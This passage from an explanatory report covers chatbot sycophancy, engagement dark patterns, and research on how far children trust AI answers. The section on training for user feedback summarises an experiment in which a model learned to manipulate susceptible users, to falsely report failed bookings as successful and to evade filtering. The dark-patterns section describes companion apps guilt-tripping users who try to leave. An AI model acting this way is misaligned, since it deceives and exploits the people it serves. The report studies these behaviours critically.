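OpenAI's account is broadly credible because the company was admitting a mistake. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, because it changed several things at once and presents the explanation as an early assessment. It also doesn't report whether conversations became longer. In March, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had already received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users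 lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. The April update therefore probably strengthened a tendency that already existed.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

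Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a more extreme version of the problem in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that behaved well in almost all of their test situations. They trained it in repeated rounds on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

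Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who described a temptation, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement. When the booking tool was broken, it claimed that failed ticket bookings had succeeded. It also left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views when users revealed their own opinions in questions about politics.

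Every simulated user in these experiments rewarded the bad behaviour, so the results so far are not very surprising. The more important test, in the conversations about temptation, made only 2% of the users susceptible. Their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave higher marks to encouragement. The other 98% came across as independent and gave higher marks to sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and advise everyone else properly, which earned a higher total score than treating all users the same way. The result held even when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

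Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead. Published tests for sycophancy mostly failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the originals.

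The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. It had no real users, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges because training on longer ones proved unstable. It also did not compare minors with adults, so it remains unclear whether signs of youth could work as a cue in the same way. The experiment does give a reason to distrust averages, since a company could find that its chatbot treats nearly everyone well and still miss a small group that it treats badly.

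### Features that prolong use

Some of the same behaviour comes from the product around the model. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, gives the fullest catalogue of such designs. A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards what serves the company and against what they want or intend. The researchers collected dark patterns from earlier work on websites, games and social media, kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. They had not yet seen some of the patterns in any chatbot, so the catalogue shows what is possible but does not measure how common or harmful each pattern is. It includes unintended patterns, since a language model can produce a dark pattern that no designer chose.

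**Closing questions and offers** remove the natural end of an exchange. Joshi and colleagues compare them to infinite scrolling, in which a social media feed never ends. ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a question or a suggested next step, and ChatGPT has also used teasers, which hint at something interesting and offer to reveal it. Users can accept with one word, but if they leave they pass up something they have just heard about.

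**Memory** saves people from explaining themselves again, and it lets a chatbot bring up last week's exam or a quarrel with a friend. It also makes leaving harder, because a rival product starts with no shared history. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". A company could charge people to keep their history, though Joshi and colleagues found no case of this. They also warn that a chatbot could use stored information to repeat the kind of persuasion that worked on a user before.

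**First-person feelings** expressed by a chatbot give people social reasons to keep talking. A companion chatbot may discuss a film it claims to have watched, or express disappointment when the user wants to go. Replika describes its product as "a companion that truly cares". Knowing that the companion is software offers limited protection. In the podcast report *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), Michal Luria, who co-wrote the catalogue, says that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, but that users respond socially anyway.

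Sycophancy can also keep users talking. When researchers working with Common Sense Media told a companion that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "Don't let what others think dictate how much we talk, okay?" Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* reports the exchange and quotes Common Sense Media's judgement that Character.AI's companions "are programmed to please".

**Constant availability** removes the interruptions that end most human conversations. A friend gets tired or has to go to dinner, but a chatbot answers within seconds, even at two in the morning. In Chai's tests, slower replies shortened conversations, by about 3% with one second of added delay and about 6% with two. A company can put a stopping point back in, but its design affects how well it works. ChatGPT has a pop-up that suggests a break after long use. On the version that Joshi and colleagues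 reproduce, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the way out is small text reading "This was helpful".

**Unprompted messages** start conversations that the user had not planned. An alert from a companion chatbot can look like a text from a friend, so ignoring it may feel rude. The message can also withhold content. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that were locked, then suggested that they might one day upgrade to the paid version together.

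**Streaks and rewards** give people a reason to return besides the conversation itself. Replika users who log in on consecutive days earn rewards they can spend on clothes for the character or furniture for its room. Replies can also act as rewards, because a language model's answers vary and the next one may be funnier or more affectionate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit this by making replies more random.

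Some apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. One companion app, Cute AI, sent a message begging a user not to "leave cruelly". Others mention a secret or a photograph to make the user curious. Experiments have found that such messages keep people chatting.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a given behaviour comes from training or product design. A closing question could come from a line in the system prompt, reinforcement learning, or both. Joshi and colleagues point out that different platforms show different patterns, which suggests that companies' choices matter even where a model produces the words.

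### Warmth can make a chatbot less accurate

A friendly manner may encourage people to keep talking, and it can also make the answers worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) provides the best evidence for the effect on accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

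The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, it was 11 points, and with both a false belief and an emotion it was 12.1. In one of their examples, a user who is feeling down says that he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. (The paper's abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.)

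For the girl with the bridge, the risky message would be something like "I'm upset because my teacher hated my first draft, and I think the Romans built the bridge." She gives the chatbot both her mistake and a reason to be gentle about it.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, so the training had not damaged them generally. The warm models' replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The most telling check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but weaker and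 less consistent.

The study may not reflect ordinary use, since large companies may train warmth more carefully than the researchers did, and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. It also measured errors rather than engagement, so it doesn't show that companies make chatbots less accurate by trying to keep people talking. That would also require evidence that warmth lengthens conversations or brings people back, and that it does so for young users. The researchers don't think the trade-off is inevitable. They suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, although they did not test this.

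### Telling service from capture

Many of these features have a good use. A tutor who ends an explanation with "Can you tell me why the ice floats?" prolongs the conversation, but the pupil may learn more from answering than from the explanation. A question can also be a safety check. When Sheen and colleagues tested chatbots with questions from fictional children about losing weight, part of the problem was that the chatbots asked nothing further. Joshi and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can improve an answer, that streaks are not always harmful and that some people seek out role-play.

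Long or frequent use may also mean that a product is valuable. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. The technology site The Decoder, summarising the *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's main measures of success. A teenager who returns every evening raises those rates equally whether he comes because the chatbot explains chemistry well or because it is the only place where nobody contradicts him.

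A randomised trial could show whether the questions a chatbot asks at the end of its replies help teenagers learn or mainly prolong the conversation. A company could turn these questions off for half of the teenagers using its homework assistant and leave everything else unchanged. If that half sent fewer messages but finished as much work and did equally well in a test without the chatbot a week later, the questions had mostly been taking up their time. If they learned less, the questions had been teaching them something. The company could also ask users at the start how long they meant to stay and, the next day, ask those who stayed longer whether they were glad they had. A setting to turn the questions off would provide further evidence if it was easy to find and the company reported how many people turned them off and kept them off.

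Goodbyes are the easiest case to judge because the user has just said she wants to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies farewell messages in companion apps, told Karpas that people who stayed longer did not enjoy the conversation more. This suggests that they didn't stay because the app had offered them something better, though the evidence applies only to goodbyes.

Any such trial with minors would also need to measure sleep, schoolwork and time with friends, and to report results for its heaviest users separately, because a feature could help most teenagers a little while keeping a few up at night. The girl in Ofcom's tracking data who kept reopening PolyBuzz was one child among 701, so her use would barely affect an average.

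## Experiments on whom children believe

The chatbot's invention of a bridge-builder named Thomas Harlow harms the girl only if she believes it. Developmental psychologists were studying how children choose whom to believe long before ChatGPT existed, first with people as the sources and later with computers, robots and voice assistants. Only a few of their studies use chatbots, and most of the children in them were under eight, but the experiments still show which cues children look for and how those cues change with age.

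### How a selective trust experiment works

The standard test has two stages. The British Psychological Society describes a version with two small humanoid robots. In the first stage, the child watches a video in which a woman asks the robots to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets the names right and the other gets them all wrong. In the second stage, the child sees unfamiliar objects, such as blobby pieces of plastic, and a researcher asks which robot the child would go to for their names. Each robot then offers a different made-up word, such as "gobi" or "danu", and the child says which one seems right.

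Researchers use made-up words such as "gobi" and "danu" so that children can't already know the answer and have to rely on one of the robots. If the robots disagreed about a real animal, a child might already know its name, and her choice wouldn't show which robot she trusted. Children who ignored the robots' earlier answers would side with the accurate one about half the time, so a rate well above half shows that they remembered which robot had been right and acted on it. Researchers also vary the colour of the accurate robot so that a preference for one colour can't explain the result.

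Learning words is a natural task for preschoolers, who have to trust other people for most names. The girl with the bridge is in a similar position, because "Thomas Harlow" is as new to her as "gobi".

The test measures whether a child uses a source's past accuracy when choosing what to believe. It does not measure whether she can spot a mistake about something unfamiliar, because the mistakes that reveal the unreliable informant are about familiar objects such as hairbrushes. Some researchers have the child choose between two informants, while others show her only one and record whether she accepts the new word it teaches.

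### Robots and people as teachers

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five a single informant each, either a robot or an adult. The informant named familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then named new ones. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the informant had been inaccurate, the younger children trusted the adult more than the robot, while the older children distrusted both to a similar degree.

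Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar leniency towards people among 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. The study compared children's trust in a voice assistant, a robot and a human. The children trusted or distrusted each machine according to how accurate it had been, but they generally trusted people, even people who had just been wrong. In both studies, children seemed to judge machines more strictly than they judged adults, so neither study supports the idea that very young children believe whatever a machine tells them.

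Some experiments test whether children trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate human. The New Daily (2023) describes one in which a woman gave familiar objects silly names while a robot named them correctly, and then both named unfamiliar objects. Five-year-olds tended to follow the robot. A new group did the same when the researchers replaced the humanoid robot with a small truck-shaped one, so the robot did not need a face and limbs for children to follow it. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference poster, reports a difference between ages with informants who did not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, whereas five-year-olds also sided with the robot in this study.

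*When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024) seems to contradict this picture. In the study, 111 children aged three to six watched online videos of a human and a robot. Depending on the group, both were reliable, only the human was, or only the robot was. Children generally followed whichever had been right, and leaned towards the robot when both had. They also tended to prefer the robot on social questions, such as whom they would tell a secret or want as a friend. When asked who had done things on purpose, they picked the unreliable human but not the unreliable robot.

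Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the children had to do. In Li and Yow's Singapore study, each child met only one informant, so a child with a mild preference for robots could still accept every word an adult taught her, and the preference would barely show. Stower and colleagues made children choose between two equally reliable informants, where even a mild preference decides the answer. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, points out that novelty may also play a part, since children may find a talking robot more exciting than a talking adult. The studies also overlap less than their titles suggest. Young children in Singapore favoured people only after the informant had been wrong, and Stower and colleagues had no group in which the human and the robot were both wrong.

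The effects of age are harder to reconcile. Dolan reports that preference for the human increased with age in that study, while the other experiments found five-year-olds more willing than three-year-olds to follow a robot. The shift towards the human was strongest in the group where only the human had been reliable, so children may care more about accuracy as they grow up, which would move them towards whichever had been accurate. This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it by running both designs on the same children.

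### What children do after a mistake

In the standard test, an informant is either reliable or unreliable from the start. A chatbot is more like a source that has been right for a while and then makes a mistake. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recreated that situation in an online word-guessing game. In separate studies, 168 American children aged four to seven and 168 adults played with a partner on video, either a humanoid robot called Nao or a young woman called Anne.

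In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, and the player then chose a name. A bell or buzzer signalled whether the choice was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, the partner admitted it, admitted it and apologised, or gloated about giving the wrong name, depending on the group.

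| When the player chose | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, knowing nothing about the partner | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

The ranges cover the groups of players, and random choice would give 33%. At every age, most players trusted a stranger immediately and forgave one mistake, but their trust fell sharply after the second.

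Six- and seven-year-olds lost more trust than adults. The share of rounds in which they followed their partner fell by 45 percentage points once the mistakes began, compared with 33 points for adults. The paper's title is a little misleading here, because this comparison combines players who had a robot partner with players who had a human one. Flanagan and colleagues found no overall difference between the two. The older children in their study were sceptical of bad partners in general, so the result is weak evidence about machines in particular. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) also found no substantial difference in *Shall I Trust You?*, a study of how children gained, lost and regained trust while playing in person with a robot or a human.

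It is unclear why adults were more forgiving. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults know from experience that people and machines are rarely right or wrong all the time, so they don't abandon a source after a few bad answers. The adults also played alone for an online research panel, while a researcher talked each child through the game on Zoom. Some adults may have cared less about winning. Good judgement doesn't easily explain why more than half of those whose human partner had boasted of misleading them twice still followed her in the next round.

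Flanagan and colleagues found that six- and seven-year-olds were more willing to keep following a robot that apologised than a human who gave the same apology. They think children may regard a person's apology as politeness but a machine's as sincere. Chatbots apologise fluently and often when users correct them, so an apology could preserve trust that the mistake should have reduced. This is only a possibility, because the finding comes from an exploratory analysis with 28 children of all ages in each group. The families were also unusually well educated, with a college degree in 98% of the children's homes.

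### Facts from a device, personal matters from a person

Children also consider what a source is likely to know. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared an unfamiliar voice assistant with a human. Each of its two studies included 40 children aged four or five and 40 aged seven or eight. In one study, the children heard both answer questions and decided which to believe. In the other, they chose which to ask.

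Older children were more inclined than younger ones to trust the device on facts and to trust the human, introduced as a friend of the experimenter, on personal questions about the experimenter. They made the same distinction when choosing whom to ask. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, a conference talk on this research, Girouard (2021) adds that the younger children trusted the device even for personal information about the researcher, and attributed more human-like qualities to it. A four-year-old may therefore ask a speaker what Daddy is thinking, while an eight-year-old is more likely to ask it a factual question, such as how far away the Moon is.

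The eight-year-old's rule is sensible, but following it means she asks machines factual rather than personal questions, such as who built a bridge, and a chatbot can invent answers to these. Children who accepted an informant's statement were more likely to remember it later, which suggests that they may also remember a false answer after the conversation ends if they accept it. Having a voice assistant at home made no difference to whom children chose to ask, so familiarity with such devices does not explain the older children's preference.

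*Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants* reports that this change starts even earlier. Four-year-olds preferred to ask a person, while five-year-olds increasingly preferred the technological source. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who led the voice-assistant research, said on the podcast Parenting Understood (2025) that in her studies, trust in technology over people starts low, peaks at around ages seven to ten, and then declines as children become more discerning.

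That peak falls close to the age at which Flanagan and colleagues found the most scepticism, but the findings are compatible. Girouard-Hallam is describing how much children favour technology over people, while Flanagan and colleagues measured how quickly children gave up on a partner of either type that kept getting things wrong. A seven-year-old can prefer a machine for facts and still give up on it after two wrong answers.

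### Choosing between a chatbot, a grown-up and a doctor

In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard at the University of Michigan asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather go to with questions about their own health. The children chose between a doctor and a chatbot, between a doctor and a grown-up, and between a grown-up and a chatbot, and explained each choice.

Asked to choose between two sources, 98% of the children picked the doctor over the chatbot and 96% picked the doctor over the grown-up. When the choice was between the chatbot and a grown-up who was not a doctor, 60% preferred to take a health question to the grown-up, a statistically significant majority, and 40%, or 50 children, preferred the chatbot. When explaining this choice, 38% of the children mentioned how credible the source was and 29% mentioned their beliefs about technology. Some referred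 to what people can and can't do, or to how comfortable they would feel with a person. The children recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but has no experience of illness and cannot empathise.

The comparison with a grown-up is probably more useful, because a child with a worry at bedtime usually can't ask a doctor. The child's real alternatives may be asking a parent, asking a chatbot or keeping quiet, and the study did not include keeping quiet. Because the children stated a preference without reading any answers, the result does not show whether they would have believed a particular reply or noticed a mistake in it. The work is so far only a student presentation at a university symposium, and its summary does not separate seven-year-olds from fourteen-year-olds, who might differ a great deal.

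In another student presentation from the same laboratory, Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) described a plan for a more direct test. In the experiment, 216 children aged 7 to 14 would judge answers to health-related science questions from a human or a chatbot. The answers would contain fabricated facts, errors of logic or typing mistakes. A child who catches a typing mistake but misses a fabricated fact would be judging how polished an answer looks, which is where language models are strongest. The researchers had not begun collecting data when they presented the plan.

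### When children build the chatbot

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 build their own chatbots in workshops, rather than judge a finished product as is usual. The learners wrote a purpose, a personality and rules, and adjusted sliders for traits such as confidence and transparency. A chatbot hedged its answers at low confidence, suggested that the user check them at medium, and stated them flatly at high. The transparency slider controlled how openly it explained its limits.

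The researchers scored each slider 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, and compared the final settings of 119 chatbots.

| Builders | Number of learners | Number of chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third grade | 76 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Ages 10 to 13 | 24 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| Ages 14 to 18 | 15 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups gave their chatbots more confidence and less transparency than the teenagers aged 14 to 18 did. Ozturk and colleagues cautiously suggest that younger children treat sounding certain as a sign of trustworthiness, while older ones want a chatbot to admit what it does not know.

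Another possible explanation is that the younger builders were joking. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds made, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One included the instruction "Never admit you're wrong". A child who built one of the ten explained that it had to seem sure it was right even when it was wrong, so the child turned its confidence up, but set a study helper's to medium so that it would accept correction. This child understood that tone and accuracy are different. Jokes can't explain the whole gap, though, because it was at least as large among chatbots for schoolwork (2.69 for ages 10 to 13 and 2.13 for ages 14 to 18).

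The more serious problem is that the older groups were small, with only 24 learners aged 10 to 13 and 15 aged 14 or older. The statistical tests also counted each chatbot separately, although the 24 younger builders made 58 of them, so one child's taste could count several times. The 10- to 13-year-olds attended a two-day summer camp, while the older teenagers met online once a week for several weeks and had more time to think about their settings. Ozturk and colleagues say that age alone cannot explain the differences and call the comparison exploratory.

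The interviews may prove more important than the sliders. One child had built a science chatbot and another designed to give false answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". The child knew that the second chatbot gave false answers, but took "trustworthy" to mean working as designed. The youngest children sometimes judged moral character instead. According to a teacher, one class decided that a chatbot based on a character from a shared story was untrustworthy because the character had eaten a whole picnic.

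If children use the word "trust" in different ways, their answers to "Do you trust AI?" will be hard to compare. One child may mean that it gets facts right, another that it does what she asks, and another that it is nice to her. Testing whether niceness makes children believe a chatbot more requires experiments that vary its manner and keep its answers the same.

The workshop software also planted errors. Whenever a separate model classified a child's instructions as vague or incoherent, the program rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but still fluent, with no sign of the change on the screen. One middle-school-age child, annoyed by the false answers, added a rule to always double-check information, and felt reassured when the words "double check the information" appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. The replies did improve, but the software stopped planting errors once a child's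 instructions were good enough, so the new rule may have helped only for that reason. Ordinary chatbots have no mechanism that stops false answers once instructions are good enough, and a line about checking is not evidence that the program checked anything.

### Children with real language-model answers

In a few studies, researchers have watched children use an actual language model. In spring 2023, Vahedian Movahed and Martin gave 63 pupils at an American public school a few minutes each with a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs or shoes (*Ask Me Anything*, 2025). About a third were first-graders, and the rest were in grades six to eight. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. Pupils generally trusted it and described it as "smart" and "knowledgeable".

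Some children tested the chatbot first. A seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, questions she could already answer, and concluded from the correct replies that she could rely on it. Her test resembled the selective trust experiment, with questions about dinosaurs instead of hairbrushes. This is a good way to judge a person, because someone who knows basic facts about dinosaurs often has a sense of what else they do and don't know. It works less well with a language model, because the facts a twelve-year-old already knows tend to be widely repeated ones that models seldom get wrong. The chatbot can answer her questions correctly and still invent an answer about an obscure fossil.

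The opposite problem appears when children know nothing about the subject. *AI just keeps guessing (2025)* is a study that used visual puzzles to help children identify a model's reasoning errors. It cites middle-school pupils who found ChatGPT's inaccurate answer to a technical question convincing because the text was clearly organised. Longer explanations had a similar effect on the adults in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

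Children who see a chatbot make mistakes trust it less, and may come to trust it too little. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) held a workshop on ChatGPT with 26 middle-school girls, who overtrusted it at first. After the researchers deliberately showed them its limitations and mistakes, the girls became disillusioned with what it could do but remained hopeful about future versions. This doesn't mean their judgement improved, since a girl who doubts everything the chatbot tells her is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The study was small, and its reported design had no comparison group. It can show that the girls' opinions changed, but not how long the change would last or whether it would affect homework.

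None of these studies isolates the effect of a confident tone. Children prefer to learn from confident people rather than hesitant ones, and *Mindful Machines*, a University of Montana student project presented in April 2026, tests whether the same is true of AI. Sixty-four children aged five to eight watched videos in which one informant answered confidently and the other hesitantly, then chose the answer they thought was correct. The informants were human in half of the trials and AI in the other half. The published summary describes the design but gives no results. Even if children clearly preferred the confident AI, that would not show what they do when the confident answer is false and they have a reason to care about it, as they do in schoolwork.

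### Obvious errors and hidden ones

The main weakness of this research for judging chatbots is that its errors are so easy to spot. Most of the experiments use robots or scripted voices, and the unreliable informant misnames objects that any three-year-old knows, such as a hairbrush. In the word-guessing game, a buzzer marked each mistake. Children did well under these conditions, and many became suspicious, as they should have. But a chatbot is usually right and rarely misnames familiar objects, and children get no signal when it invents a person, such as an engineer.

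Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gets one homework question in twenty wrong and a child recognises one in four of those mistakes. She will notice an error about once in every eighty questions. Flanagan and colleagues found that most children forgave a single wrong answer and withdrew their trust after two in a row. If the mistakes fell at random, even a child who recognised all of them would see two in a row only about once in four hundred pairs of questions. A child who tracked accuracy perfectly would therefore judge the chatbot a very good source, which would be correct on average but would give her no warning about Thomas Harlow.

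A source that is nearly always right may also give children little practice in doubting it. Evan Orticio, who studies how children respond to misinformation, told Scientific American that restricting children to "kid-friendly" sites may be a mistake, because it can prevent them from learning to tell true from false. His argument concerns websites, and it would be odd to make chatbots less accurate just to give children practice. But it suggests that as chatbots make fewer errors, children may become less vigilant and find the remaining errors harder to catch.

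In *Ask Me Anything*, an eighth-grader asked a chatbot when the first Jordan was made, and it replied that the first Jordan shoes were released in 1984. Nike made the shoe for the basketball player Michael Jordan in 1984 but did not sell it until 1985. The answer was fluent, relevant and only a year off, and a pupil who already knew the date 1984 would probably have trusted the chatbot's next answer more because of it.

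## Experiments in which pupils are given wrong answers

The eighth-grader who asked about the first Jordans got no warning that the date was a year out, and pupils who use a chatbot for real work usually get no warning of errors either. They may notice an error anyway, copy it into their homework, or go on believing it for years. Pupils don't always believe the errors they copy, since they can copy an answer without reading it properly and forget it by the evening. Most experiments on this use mathematics or science, where researchers can easily establish the right answer.

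### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The largest experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and practice and exam scores both counted towards the pupils' grades.

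The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others used "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with an instruction to act as a tutor. The rest used "GPT Tutor", which ran the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Those instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

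| Help during practice | Average practice score (out of 100) | Average exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same. But pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam scores.

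An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines how much of this was due to wrong answers. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", so the researchers sent GPT Base that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and in about 8% it used the right method but made a calculation error.

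These errors greatly lowered the pupils' practice scores. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that pupils with GPT Base scored about 36 points higher than pupils with textbooks on a problem that the chatbot always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on a problem where it always used a wrong method. Many pupils must have accepted wrong answers to problems that some of them could have solved with a textbook.

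The same errors had little effect on exam scores. A wrong method in practice lowered the score on the matching exam problem by about 3 points more, which could easily be chance, and there was only weak evidence that calculation errors carried over. Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm mainly because pupils let it do their practice for them. This would also explain why its mistakes had little effect on the exam, because a pupil who copies a solution without working through it learns neither the method nor the error. GPT Tutor's success can't confirm this, since that version both avoided errors and withheld the answers.

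Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students on a physics course each had a chatbot solve a problem. Most used GPT-5.4 mini, and all 20 solutions were correct. A repeat of the Turkish experiment today would probably show higher practice scores, but more accurate answers are also more tempting to copy.

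Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a more favourable result with undergraduates, who studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with access to AI did better on a test taken without it, and still did somewhat better a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The students were older and the task was different, so the difference from the Turkish result may not be due to better models. In both experiments, students who handed the work over to the chatbot tended to learn less.

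### When pupils have to judge the answer

Bastani and colleagues measured whether pupils used wrong answers, but not how many pupils suspected them. Solyst and colleagues asked children directly, in a workshop with 26 middle-school girls. The girls saw screenshots of five real ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong, and the girls marked them as correct in 59% of their judgements.

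The most convincing wrong answer, which 73% accepted, was a set of numbered steps for adding a line break to a Google Docs comment. Another wrong answer was a list of research papers, and girls who accepted it pointed to the dates and to titles that seemed to fit the topic.

The remaining wrong answer was a long multiplication, 32,874 × 34,918, for which ChatGPT had given 1147010. The last digit shows that this is wrong, because 4 × 8 is 32 and so the product must end in 2. In one of the two workshop groups, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves. Others saw them and joined in, and only 36% of that group accepted the answer. In the other group hardly anyone tried it, and 67% accepted the answer, although these girls attended a weekly technology programme and had more experience of computing. One girl reasoned that calculators had managed such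 sums for years. The percentages are rough, because each group had 12 to 14 girls. Most of the girls probably knew enough to catch the error but didn't think to use that knowledge.

*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, reports better results from younger children. At an English primary school, a humanoid robot read out answers written by GPT-3.5 to 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11. For each of 20 maths questions, the pupils wrote down their own answer, heard the robot's, and rated it on a row of five faces. They recognised 72% of the wrong answers and 76.5% of the right ones.

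Children who had got the question right recognised 81% of the robot's wrong answers. For children who had got it wrong, the counts in the paper's charts imply about 64%. That is still high, probably because a child only has to disagree with the robot to call it wrong. If the right answer is 14, a child who has written 12 can reject the robot's 15 without knowing how to do the sum, but she would also reject a correct 14.

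The children in this experiment had several advantages in catching errors that pupils doing homework don't have. They had already worked on the question, they were asked to judge every reply, and half of the replies contained a mistake. The robot also apologised and gave the right answer after each mistake, so the children soon learned to expect more mistakes.

Evidence on teenagers is thinner. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* reports that older children notice more mistakes. This student project had collected 149 of a planned 288 responses from children aged 7 to 14. But the mistakes it tested were grammatical, and chatbots usually state invented facts in correct grammar. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), a case study of ChatGPT in a physics laboratory session that draws lessons for high schools, is closer to ordinary schoolwork. Students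 said they needed to know the physics to tell whether an answer was trustworthy, yet in most exchanges the groups seemed to accept what ChatGPT wrote as true.

### One wrong step, read by two pupils

An invented example shows what knowing the method changes. Suppose a chatbot solves the equation 5 − 2(*x* − 3) = 1 as follows:

5 − 2*x* − 6 = 1

−2*x* − 1 = 1

−2*x* = 2

*x* = −1

The error is in the first line. Multiplying −2 by −3 gives +6, so the line should be 5 − 2*x* + 6 = 1, and the solution is *x* = 5.

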